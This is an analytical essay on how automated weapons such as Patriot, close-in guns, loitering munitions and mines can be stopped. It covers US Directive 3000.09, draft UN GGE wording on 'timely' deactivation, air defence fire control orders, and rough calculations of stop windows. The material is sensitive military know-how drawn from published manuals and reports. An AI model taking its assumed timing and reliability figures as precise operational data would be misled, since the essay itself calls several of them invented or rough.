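# Deactivation and disengagement requirements for automated weapons: what they achieve in practice

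## How an automated engagement runs and where it can be stopped

An automated weapon is one that can select and attack targets without a further human decision once someone has switched it on. Armed forces have fielded such weapons for decades. Older ones, mostly air defences, follow rules that engineers wrote, while some newer ones recognise targets with software that has learned from examples. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

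Any of these weapons can cause an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Military policies and draft international rules respond partly by requiring that people be able to stop the weapon. Stopping it can mean several things. Disengagement breaks off a particular engagement while the system stays on. Deactivation switches off the whole weapon or its entire ability to fire. An abort stops a weapon already launched by diverting, disarming or destroying it.

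If a rule requires that people be able to stop a weapon, the weapon needs a switch or command for stopping it. Whether that works depends on how far the engagement has gone when someone tries to stop it. An engagement is the whole sequence from detecting a target to the weapon's effect on it, and following one from beginning to end helps show where it can be stopped.

### One engagement, step by step

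Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, is a convenient example because its owners have published so much about how it works. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a manual chapter from 2000, describes a battery with one radar, a truck-mounted control station and eight launchers. Two crew members matter most for stopping a shot. According to Bertuccelli's *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004), the tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, and an assistant fires the missile and helps interpret the display.

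The earliest chance to prevent a bad engagement comes before any target appears, when commanders can leave the weapon off or run the radar with the launchers on standby. American commanders chose standby in Iraq in 2003 after a Patriot unit had shot down a British aircraft. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the system could then remain in automatic mode without firing until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, is the most useful source on what its controls do in practice.

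Once the radar detects an object, the computer joins its successive positions into a track, a record of where the object has been that appears on screen as a moving symbol. The crew sees this symbol rather than the object. That is usually harmless, but radar interference can create a track when no object is there, and the later steps of labelling, choosing a launcher and firing all rely on the track. An operator can catch the error at this stage only by questioning a symbol that may look like any other.

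The next step is labelling the object. In the U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defence, classification establishes what type of object it is, such as a cruise missile, and identification establishes whether it is friendly or hostile. Patriot can identify targets automatically or leave identification to the crew, and a 1987 U.S. Army manual lists this setting separately from the one that governs firing. A person can help at this step by overriding a label, since the crew may know, for example, that a friendly flight is due back along that route. Hawley places the human contribution here because people bring in information that the radar does not supply.

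Much of the labelling relies on IFF (identification friend or foe). A ground unit sends a coded radio challenge, and equipment aboard a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with the right code. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is poor evidence that it is an enemy, since a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is silent too. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-46* describes a shoulder-fired missile's IFF set, which reflects this in the tones it plays to the gunner. A correct reply to the main challenge produces the tone for "positive friend". Without one, the set sends a second challenge in another mode, and a correct reply to that produces only the tone for "possible friend". A wrong reply, or none, produces short beeps meaning "unknown". If the gunner hears nothing, the IFF equipment is faulty or unconnected.

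Standing orders determine what a crew may do about an unknown target. The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) gives three settings for these orders. Under "weapons free", units may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", the normal setting, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. A pilot whose transponder has failed could therefore be fired on under weapons free but should be safe under weapons tight, unless other evidence leads the system or the crew to label the aircraft hostile. Tightening the setting is a kind of stop that applies to every target in the area at once.

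The computer then estimates where the threat is heading and when it will arrive, and assigns a launcher and a missile to it. The launch command travels to the launcher by optical fibre or radio. Up to this point, the crew can withhold or halt the shot, and a higher headquarters can forbid it. The missile also has a built-in check that prevents the rocket motor from igniting if any part of the activation and arming sequence malfunctions. This check guards against defective missiles but does not protect a friendly aircraft in the path of a working one.

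After launch, the radar picks up the missile and opens a two-way data link with it. The control computer steers the missile close to the target, where the missile's own seeker takes over part of the guidance. An operator can still abort at this stage by ordering "hold fire", an emergency order under which units must keep missiles already in flight from hitting, if that is technically possible. "Cease fire" stops further shots but lets missiles in flight carry on, so it is the wrong order when an officer realises that the target is friendly.

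Aborting a missile in flight also requires a communications link to it. The Stinger, a small heat-seeking missile, is "fire and forget", meaning it homes on its target without help from the ground. Dependence on the link varies even within the Patriot family. In the late 1980s, the Army fielded a version that can fly without the link three times longer than the standard missile, for use against distant jamming aircraft.

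The missile's fuse arms close to the target, and after that very little can be interrupted. Crews may also fire a second missile. Sometimes they fire once, check the result and fire again only if needed. Against other threats they fire two missiles, either at a set interval or almost together. A stop that comes too late for the first missile can still spare an aircraft that survived it, but only if the method of fire leaves a gap between shots.

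### Approving a shot and vetoing one

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Bertuccelli matches these modes to two older terms from the study of automation, management by consent (approval) and management by exception (veto).

Approval and veto both formally leave a person in charge, but they produce different results when the officer is distracted, confused by the display or still trying to reach headquarters. A system that requires approval does not fire, which spares a friendly aircraft but lets an enemy missile through. A system that fires unless vetoed launches an interceptor at either one.

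Crews have reasons to accept the risks of a veto. Bertuccelli roughly estimates that a missile the crew fails to engage could kill thousands of people, whereas a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. Ballistic missiles also arrive fast. The U.S. Army's 1997 manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* instructed crews to fight them in automatic mode because operators have very little time to decide. Hawley accepts that some attacks call for this much automation, particularly many missiles arriving together, but he objects to the way Patriot provides it. The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in cluttered airspace where mistaken labels are more likely, and its automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can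 influence an engagement short of halting it.

The two modes can also run side by side. A crew can set Patriot to engage ballistic missiles automatically while still requiring approval to fire on aircraft. This may be a sensible compromise, but it relies heavily on the system classifying targets correctly. If the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a ballistic missile, an officer no longer has to approve the shot and can only veto it.

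Requiring an officer's approval only delays an engagement if the officer authorises whatever the system recommends without judging it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking.

The same choice recurs higher up the chain of command. Under what the Army calls centralised control, a higher headquarters must authorise each engagement, while under decentralised control it monitors engagements and intervenes only by exception. A unit that has lost all communications switches to autonomous control and follows the latest rules it received, so a later order to stop will not reach it. Armed forces assign abort authority, the right to order a disengagement, deactivation or abort, by rank or post. The person who holds it may be some distance from the person looking at the track.

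### Stopping points by type of weapon

Operators can intervene at more points with Patriot than with most weapons. The table shows the usual arrangement for six types of weapon, though models differ, sometimes considerably. A close-in gun is a rapid-fire gun that defends a ship or base against missiles at short range. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target. A one-way attack drone flies to a chosen place and explodes there.

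| Weapon | Before firing, launch or arming | Afterwards | Built-in limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area air defence (such as Patriot) | Leave off; launchers on standby; correct the label; withhold approval or veto | Abort, while the data link holds | Self-check blocks a defective missile |
| Close-in gun | Leave off or in a mode that cannot fire by itself; hold fire | Cut the burst short; no recall of rounds already fired | Limits on the arc of fire; some rounds self-destruct |
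| Homing missile, fire-and-forget | Do not launch | Usually nothing | Some self-destruct after a set flight time |
| Loitering munition | Do not launch; restrict the search area | Call off the attack, on models with a working radio link | Endurance; a mission timer on some models |
| One-way attack drone | Do not launch; change the route or target | Often nothing; redirection on models with a link | Fuel; a self-destruct device on some models |
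| Mine | Do not lay or arm it | Usually nothing short of clearance; remote switching on some models | Timed self-destruction or self-deactivation on some models |

Some of these weapons do not fit neatly into the category of automated weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes homing missiles as semi-autonomous because a person normally picks the target, and it excludes mines. Both belong in the comparison because they pose the same problem of how to stop them, and are often harder to stop. The operator of a close-in gun can still intervene between bursts, whereas the last easy chance to stop a mine may come months before the victim arrives.

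The radio link to a loitering munition or other uncrewed weapon may fail, or an enemy may jam it. The weapon then follows its lost-link behaviour, the response its makers or operators programmed for loss of contact. It might turn back, keep circling, or continue the attack.

### Four conditions of a working stop

A stop control is therefore weak evidence that people can stop a weapon. The more useful measure is operational corrigibility, the extent to which authorised people can in practice stop or correct a fielded weapon before it does unacceptable harm. The word corrigibility comes from AI safety research, where it describes an AI system that does not obstruct its developers when they try to correct it or shut it down. Stopping a weapon during an engagement requires four conditions to hold at the same time.

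The operator or the system has to detect that the engagement is going wrong. This is easier with the silent IFF set, because the lack of any tone suggests that the equipment is broken, whereas a false track may give no sign of a fault.

*A person notices.* Someone has to be paying attention to see the sign, and has to understand it. In supervisory control, a machine acts while a person watches and may intervene. Hawley considers it unreasonable, in many respects, to expect people to do this reliably with a complex automated system. In his experience, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

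The stop window is the time between the first sign that an engagement is wrong and the last moment anyone can stop it. Within that time, someone has to notice the problem, decide to stop the engagement and send the command.

For a stop command to take effect, the person who notices a problem needs the authority to abort or quick access to someone who has it. The order must also be the right one, the communication link must work, and the weapon must be able to carry out the order.

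Because a single failure is enough to defeat the stop, the chances multiply:

P(stop works) = P(sensed) × P(noticed, if sensed) × P(time remains, if noticed) × P(command takes effect, if sent in time)

If each of the four terms has an invented value of 0.9, the result is about 0.66, so the stop would still fail about one time in three. Improving one term can also lower another. A crew that queries a track's history and checks it against another radar is more likely to notice a mistake, but has less time left to act on it.

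Some stops avoid part of this chain. A self-destruct timer works without anyone sensing or noticing anything, provided it runs out before the harm occurs. Keeping launchers on standby protects friendly aircraft even if nobody spots a fault. It also leaves the people the battery is meant to protect without a defence, unless the crew can bring a launcher back to ready before the enemy missile arrives.

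## What the rules and military doctrine require

The main public texts require that some means of stopping the weapon exist, and military doctrine specifies who may order its use. The public texts set almost no standards for the conditions that a working stop depends on, such as how many seconds an operator must have, how often the stop must succeed, or how many weapons one person may watch.

### The American directive

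The most detailed public policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in January 2023 to replace a 2012 version. It is an internal order rather than a law. It covers the design, testing and use of weapons that select their own targets, and of many that do not. Four of its provisions concern stopping a weapon, and their requirements differ despite similar wording.

The most practical requirement is that the operator's interface provide "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions", along with transparent feedback on what the system is doing. This is sensible, since a crew can hardly use a control it does not understand. But a clear procedure can still be slow. A forty-second checklist would satisfy the wording as well as a single guarded button would, even on a weapon whose engagements last fifteen seconds.

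A separate provision requires the weapon to complete engagements within a period, an area and other operational limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. This covers a loitering munition that has strayed from its search area or outlasted its mission. It gives much less protection to a friendly jet that a battery mistakes for an enemy, because a missile that hits the jet inside the battery's sector, within a minute of launch, stays within both the time and area limits. The other limits arguably include not firing at friendly forces, but the weapon would then have to recognise that its target was friendly.

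The choice between terminating and asking also depends on being able to reach an operator. The 2012 version dealt with lost links more directly. If communications were lost, it allowed semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to engage only targets that an operator had already selected. The 2023 text has no such sentence.

The "governable" principle comes closest to what most people would call an off switch. It is one of the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020 and repeats in the directive. It requires designers to give AI capabilities "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Because the principle applies to AI, it covers an older rule-based air defence system only if the software is classed as AI. It also depends on operators noticing the unintended behaviour, and they often cannot tell that a track is false.

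The last of the four provisions defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can intervene and terminate engagements, even when the weapon has failed, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is the only provision with anything like a deadline, but an engineer cannot convert it into seconds without knowing how much damage is unacceptable and how soon after the first fault it would happen. The directive specifies neither. Its glossary explains only that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and does not mean eliminating risk by never engaging. That is reasonable, since an air defence must be able to fire to protect anyone, but the people responsible for each weapon still have to decide what is acceptable.

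The definition of an operator-supervised weapon does not itself forbid anything. A weapon whose operators cannot halt an engagement falls outside that category, so it normally needs approval from senior officials. If it uses AI, the governable principle still applies.

The directive sets no stopping time and no required success rate for the stop. Some programmes may well have such figures in unpublished requirements documents, because the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, and of concrete, testable requirements for the parts that do not use AI. The directive gives less attention to workload. The services must certify that operators have had training and must make interfaces easy to understand, but the directive does not cap the number of weapons or tracks that one operator supervises,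 or the hours spent watching them. If people who supervise for long periods tend to miss things, the lack of these caps may matter more than the lack of a stopping time.

### Who checks, and when nobody has to

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. At the second stage, the officials verify that the deactivation procedures are clear and that tests have shown the system can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming is as much a part of operational corrigibility as the stop button. It cannot save an aircraft that a missile is already chasing, but it can prevent the same error in later engagements.

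Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. The most important group is operator-supervised weapons that engage equipment rather than people, to defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack. Operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels are also exempt. The exemption seems to cover ordinary air-defence batteries and ships' close-in guns. There is a reasonable case for it, because armed forces have used such weapons for decades and a commander facing a salvo of missiles needs them to work at once. But it also removes top-level review from weapons that often leave people the least time to intervene, including the type involved in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

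The exemption also depends on how the department intends to use a weapon. A battery intended for use against missiles stays exempt even if it could mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile. The UN group of experts discussed below used a different test to decide which weapons its text should cover. According to a UN transcript of the group's last day of work, the chair stated for the record that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

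Weapons exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's requirements on interfaces, termination and testing, and officials must document why they consider a weapon exempt.

In cases of urgent military need, any of four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review requirements. The directive does not define urgency or set an end date for waivers. On a strict reading, a waiver removes the approvals but not the design duties. A weapon fielded under a waiver should therefore still have clear deactivation procedures, but the officials who would otherwise have verified them before fielding may not have done so.

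There is no clear sign that the department has reissued the directive since 2023, and Tan was still arguing in 2026 that its definitions needed no overhaul. The department's organisation is changing faster. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and plan to send the President their choice of commander by 7 January. The memo's milestones concern matters such as career fields and acquisition powers, and none sets a new rule for stopping a weapon.

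The directive already applies to every combatant command, so it would cover the new one, but it is unclear who would perform which duty. The military departments and Special Operations Command now design weapons, test them and submit them for review, while combatant commanders mainly have to use them as tested and approved. A combatant command with the "service-like authorities" Hegseth proposes might do both jobs. The department would then need to decide whether the command that wants a drone quickly should also certify its operators and submit it for review.

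### The United Nations text

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those conducting an attack to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The protocol does not require weapons to be designed so that this is possible after launch. States have been discussing whether to add a more specific rule for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus.

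From 2024 to 2026 a group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) worked on a draft set of "elements of an instrument", which might or might not become law. Under paragraph III.7.D of its *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, States should ensure that lethal autonomous weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner" and/or incorporate mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

Because the paragraph says "and/or", a weapon fails it only if it has neither safeguard. A loitering munition with no radio link satisfies it if a device destroys the munition after two hours. But if the munition begins to dive at an ambulance in the tenth minute, nobody can call it off, and the timer still has 110 minutes to run. A drone that operators can switch off by radio also satisfies the paragraph without a timer, though an enemy can remove its only safeguard by jamming the radio. Deactivation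 deals with errors that somebody has noticed, while a self-destruct device limits how long a weapon stays dangerous whether or not anyone notices a problem, so a weapon needs both to be covered against both kinds of failure.

There are practical reasons for offering the choice. A compulsory radio link would rule out weapons meant for places where an enemy jams radio signals, and small gun rounds have no room for one. Other measures in the same list also limit the harm from a weapon that cannot be recalled. States should limit its types of target, its duration, its area and the number of engagements it can undertake by itself, and should ensure that it cannot "significantly" change its own mission without human intervention. For example, a two-hour timer is less worrying if the weapon is confined to empty sea than if it is over a town. How far these limits compensate for the lack of a way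 to stop the weapon depends on how tightly a commander sets them, and the text gives no figures for that either.

The text's legal force was weak because it says only that the measures "should" be taken, lists them as examples, and does not define "timely". The group had also agreed that no part would be final until the whole text was final.

By the summer of 2026, the control measures had moved to paragraph 36 of a draft final report. On 1 September, Bonnie Docherty listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon among the paragraph's components and urged states to keep it, in a statement published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Two days later the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated a revision. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging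 Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, records his explanation. He described several changes to the control measures as stylistic and did not mention removing the deactivation clause. He did remove a paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report probably keeps some form of the deactivation clause. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting the following week that the agreed elements specify how states exercise control and human judgement, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. But it is not certain that the clause survived, because Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed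 changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

Even a clause that survived intact would have created no new duty. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye declared that it understood the references to control and human judgement as setting no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, and that they should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The declaration does not bind other states, but it gives a fair idea of how Türkiye would apply the text.

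The Review Conference in November 2026 was to decide what would happen next. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains unsettled. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American as well as Russian opposition. No treaty specifically requires automated weapons to have a stop function, except for rules on mines and torpedoes, some of which are more than a century old.

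### What other governments and the Red Cross ask for

NATO's 2021 strategy on artificial intelligence includes a governability principle. It calls for allies to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" when a system shows unintended behaviour. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty governments have endorsed, contains almost the same sentence. Both texts closely resemble the American principle of 2020, so their agreement is weak evidence that governments reached the same view independently. They are slightly looser than the American principle because they give disengagement and deactivation as examples, which lets a government choose another response. Neither text is legally binding.

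Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, sets out how to manage AI across defence, from office software to weapons. It relies largely on named responsible officers, risk assessment and assurance. It is too broad to set a stopping time for a missile battery, but it makes someone answerable for whether the weapon's team has set one.

In a 2022 working paper for the UN experts, China listed five characteristics of unacceptable autonomous weapons: they are lethal, they operate without human control throughout the task, nobody can terminate their operation once it has started, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn and evolve beyond human expectations. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, in which case adding any means of termination, however unreliable, takes it out of the category. China's description of acceptable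 weapons is far more demanding, because people must be able to suspend them at any time. Most real weapons fall between the two descriptions. For example, an operator can abort a Patriot missile, but only during part of its flight.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, has asked since 2021 for human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls on states to keep the detail of the control measures and proposes two additions that would matter even if operators could not stop a weapon. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the second would limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles.

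The argument for the second restriction is that some targets change legal status more readily than others. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target in the morning and protected by the afternoon, whereas a tank very rarely stops being military. If an autonomous weapon is sent after the bus, someone has to stop it when the soldiers get off. A weapon limited to tanks needs this intervention less often, although it may still mistake a tractor for a tank or hit people standing beside a real one.

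### Orders that stop a shot

Policies do not specify who gives the order to stop. Doctrine, the written guidance on how armed forces fight, is much more exact. American air defence doctrine, for example, separates standing permissions from orders about a particular target.

The standing permissions are the weapons control statuses, which run from least to most restrictive as free, tight and hold. A more restrictive status protects unidentified friendly aircraft without relying on anyone to notice an error in time, but it also lets through enemy aircraft that the crew cannot identify.

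Fire control orders override the status in a particular case. They sound alike, and only one of them extends to missiles in the air.

| Order | Effect on further shots | Missiles already in flight | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cease engagement | The unit breaks off its action against one target | Continue to the target | To turn to a more urgent target |
| Cease fire | The unit stops firing but keeps tracking | Continue to the target | To avoid two units or a fighter attacking the same aircraft |
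| Hold fire | The unit stops firing at once | The crew must keep them from hitting, if technically possible | Emergency protection of a friendly aircraft |

In the terms used here, cease engagement and cease fire are orders to disengage, and hold fire is an order to both disengage and abort. Older Army manuals include one more order, "stop fire", for a hazard inside the unit, such as an unsafe launcher. Anyone who sees the hazard may give the order.

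Higher-level commanders hold authority over targets. The area air defence commander, who is responsible for air defence across a whole theatre, normally sets the control status and may delegate that power. A ground commander may impose a stricter status on local units without permission but needs permission to loosen it, which favours restraint. Senior commanders also hold and delegate the authority to engage, and they commonly delegate it further down for ballistic missiles than for aircraft because a missile leaves no time to consult headquarters.

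When a unit loses all contact with its headquarters and switches to autonomous control, its own commander takes full responsibility for its fire. This makes stopping easier in one respect, because the person with the authority is now in or near the control station. But headquarters supplied much of the information that would prompt a stop, such as news that a friendly flight is returning early by an unplanned route. A unit cut off under weapons free is in the worst position, because it still has broad permission to fire but has lost its best means of checking identities.

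### The dispute over vague wording

Governments that prefer flexible wording have a serious argument, because a single numerical standard would not suit every weapon. Brazil, agreeing with Britain, told the UN experts that the control a weapon needs varies with the system, the environment and the mission, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If a treaty guaranteed operators thirty seconds in which to stop every engagement, it would outlaw a ship's gun that opens fire on a missile ten seconds away, but barely constrain a drone that circles for two hours. If it required a success rate for the stop, designers could meet it by making weapons break off at the slightest doubt. That would help protect friendly aircraft, but it would also help any enemy who learned how to create doubt.

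Some governments go further and would leave the matter to each state. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that states should decide the specific forms and methods of human control for themselves. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. That phrase describes the attitude of the person using the weapon. A commander can act carefully and in good faith while launching a weapon that nobody can call back, so the proposal would drop the question of whether the weapon can be stopped.

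Critics reply that a flexible rule tends to fail where it is most needed. They objected most clearly to the words "as feasible", which the September revision added to the paragraph on exercising judgement and control. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's session, Sri Lanka said these words turn a legal duty into "a discretionary operational preference". In intense fighting, a commander could declare human monitoring unfeasible and proceed without it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots feared that the revised wording would let states choose among the control measures rather than treat them as a minimum. Varella also reports that when delegations rejected "human control" because the words do not appear in existing law, Pakistan answered that the test should be whether a safeguard can meet present challenges, regardless of its origin.

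The critics are right that words such as "timely", "appropriate" and "feasible" do little by themselves. A rule requiring timely deactivation cannot exclude any weapon unless some observation could show that a weapon was too slow to stop. Even if no single number suits every weapon, a rule could require each state to work out a stop window for each weapon and type of mission, set a minimum success rate and a maximum workload for its operators, and test the weapon against those figures. The gun and the drone would then have different limits, and either could fail its test. The American directive already names an official who could oversee the reliability part of this. Secrecy would remain an obstacle, because an enemy could learn from a published stop window how long the defenders may hesitate, but a state could show the figures to its legislature or to allies without publishing them.

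Even precise rules would provide only limited evidence. One delegate argued, in another United Nations transcript, that the concept of human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon commits a violation. Written rules serve that purpose well, because after an accident an investigator can use them to establish what the designers had to provide, who had the authority to order hold fire, and which status was in force. They also record what governments intended and how they divided the right to stop the weapon. Only timing measurements, trials and accident files can establish whether an officer with that right has ever noticed a mistake, chosen the correct order and had it take effect before impact.

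## How much time there is to stop an engagement

Governments have left "timely" undefined, but an engineer can work out roughly what it would have to mean for a particular weapon. The method is to add up every delay between the moment an engagement goes wrong and the moment a stop takes effect, then compare the total with the time the weapon needs to do harm. A stop can work only if

t(sense) + t(notice) + t(decide) + t(send) + t(effect) < T(harm)

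The clock starts when the engagement goes wrong, for example when a computer labels a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile.

| Term | Time it covers |
|---|---|
| t(sense) | From the error until some sign of it reaches the crew |
| t(notice) | From then until someone sees the sign and understands it |
| t(decide) | From then until a person with abort authority chooses to stop |
| t(send) | From then until the order or button press reaches the weapon |
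| t(effect) | From then until the weapon has actually stopped |
| T(harm) | From the error until the weapon hits something it should not |

The stop window is T(harm) minus t(sense) and t(effect). Deciding takes longer than making the choice, because people first have to understand the situation. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) places both orientation and goal-setting before any intervention, and draws its examples from cars, smart homes and warehouses.

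Rocket engineers already add up the delays in ending a flight, because a safety officer may have to destroy a rocket that strays off course. The Code of Federal Regulations (2006) required them to include the officer's decision and reaction time, along with delays in tracking, data processing, displays, command links and the destruct system. They had to calculate how much these delays vary as well as their average. The American directive on autonomous weapons contains no equivalent requirement.

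Crews of defensive weapons face a second deadline because they have to fire early enough to intercept a real missile, which limits how long they can spend checking the target. The same limit applies when the system has mislabelled an aircraft as a missile, since it will fire on the schedule for a missile.

### A ballistic missile

Bertuccelli gives flight times of six to seven minutes for the Al Hussein and three to four for the Al Samoud, two Iraqi missiles. Detecting the launch takes about 20 seconds. The Patriot crew then needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify the launch, the predicted impact point and the target's identity. Selecting a launcher and loading data into the interceptor takes another 20 seconds. These figures all come from the same student case study, so they are reliable only as rough magnitudes.

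Suppose the interceptor then needs 20 seconds to reach its target. The machine steps and the interceptor's flight together take 60 seconds. That leaves the crew 120 seconds if the target's flight is the shortest, at 180 seconds, and 360 seconds if it is the longest, at 420. Human judgement is the largest and most variable delay in this case, but there is time for even the slowest verification.

Patriot officers describe a much shorter window. One of them, First Lieutenant Justyne Foster, told AFCENT, the American air command for the Middle East, that operators have "as little as 30 seconds" to decide whether to engage. Early warning may explain the difference. Bertuccelli's sequence begins when aircraft and other outside sensors report the launch. Without those reports, a battery has to wait for its own radar to detect the missile, at a range of about 100 km according to Herrera and Foltynova's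 *How the Patriot Air Defense System Works*. A missile descending at an assumed 1,500 m/s covers that distance in 67 seconds. Allowing 9 seconds to ready the interceptor (Herrera and Foltynova's upper limit) and 20 for its flight leaves 38 seconds, minus the time detection takes.

Both figures also assume that the battery waits until the last useful moment to fire. If it is in automatic mode and launches as soon as an interceptor is ready, the crew may have only the preparation time, between 9 and 20 seconds, to prevent the launch.

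### After launch

An interceptor that flies 20 km at an assumed 1,000 m/s, about three times the speed of sound, is in the air for 20 seconds. If the abort command takes two seconds to take effect, the crew has 18 seconds to notice the mistake, decide and give the order. Longer shots allow more time, with a 40 km flight at the same speed lasting 40 seconds.

Operators can abort a missile strike after launch only if the missile has both a working command link and some means of destroying itself or turning away. If it lacks either, they have no time to abort, however far the missile has to fly.

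An accident during an American test in June 2017 showed that such a function can work. According to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* (2017), a sailor managing the data links of an Aegis warship wrongly marked the target, an incoming ballistic missile, as friendly, which triggered the self-destruct sequence of the SM-3 interceptor already in flight. In a real attack, the same mistake would have let the missile through.

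Short-range interceptors leave much less time. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives flight times of 3 to 10 seconds for the Rolling Airframe Missile. The original version was fire-and-forget, so the crew could not abort it after launch. The Sea Sparrow, another ship-defence missile, flies for 6 to 25 seconds and homes on the ship's radar beam reflected off the target. Switching off that beam should leave the missile without guidance, so the crew may have a crude way to abort even without a destruct command.

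### A sea-skimming missile

Some anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the waves so that the curve of the earth hides them from radar. In normal weather, a ship's radar can see such a missile at a distance of roughly

d = 4.12 × (√h(radar) + √h(missile))

where d is in kilometres and both heights are in metres. Ousborne, in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 article on naval air defence, uses a radar 100 feet up and a missile at 12 feet. Those heights give about 31 km, so a first sighting at 25 km is plausible.

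A missile flying at an assumed 280 m/s, about four-fifths of the speed of sound, hits the ship 89 seconds after it is first seen at 25 km. Fandom's *Sea skimming* gives a shorter warning, 25 to 60 seconds from 28 to 46 km, which implies missiles flying well above the speed of sound.

Suppose a close-in gun covers the ship and opens fire at 2 km. The National Research Council gives Phalanx, the American gun of this type, a range of 5 km but rates its effectiveness as low beyond a few kilometres. At 2 km the missile is about 7 seconds from impact, so the crew has had 82 seconds since the first sighting to stop the gun from firing. If the object is a friendly aircraft flying low towards the ship, those 82 seconds are nearly all the time the crew has to save it, because Phalanx rounds leave the barrel at 1.1 km/s and cover 2 km in about two seconds. A Navy training text, *Close-In Weapon System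 Radar*, describes a manual override that lets the operator disengage a target, but an operator who waits for the gun to fire before using it will probably be too late.

Detection range matters most because it determines how much time is left for everything else. The entry *MM38 Exocet SSM* on a naval hobby site puts the first sighting of that missile as late as 6 km from impact. It gives the horizon as the reason, but by the formula above, a radar 30 metres up should see even a missile at 1.5 metres from about 28 km. Radar clutter from the waves and a weak reflection from the small missile are more likely causes. A sighting at 6 km leaves 21 seconds before impact and 14 before the gun opens fire. The crew cannot recover the 68 seconds lost to late detection by acting faster.

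### A rapid-fire gun

The brochure for Rheinmetall's *Oerlikon Twin Gun GDF009 TREO* (2024) lists a nominal rate of fire of 1,100 rounds a minute from two 35 mm barrels, or about 18 a second. If the gun starts firing in error and a person takes three seconds to react, it will have fired about 55 rounds, roughly half of the 112 it holds ready to fire. The rest would last about another three seconds.

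The three-second reaction time is an assumption, and experiments on human supervisors are the place to look for real values, but the conclusion does not depend much on the exact figure. Standard rounds leave the barrels at 1,175 m/s and reach a person 500 metres away in under half a second. If the gun is already pointing at people, the operator cannot react in time to prevent the first hits and can only reduce the total number. The mount also turns at up to 115 degrees a second, so it can swing almost a full circle in the assumed three seconds. The accident at Lohatlha in South Africa in 2007 involved a gun of the same family.

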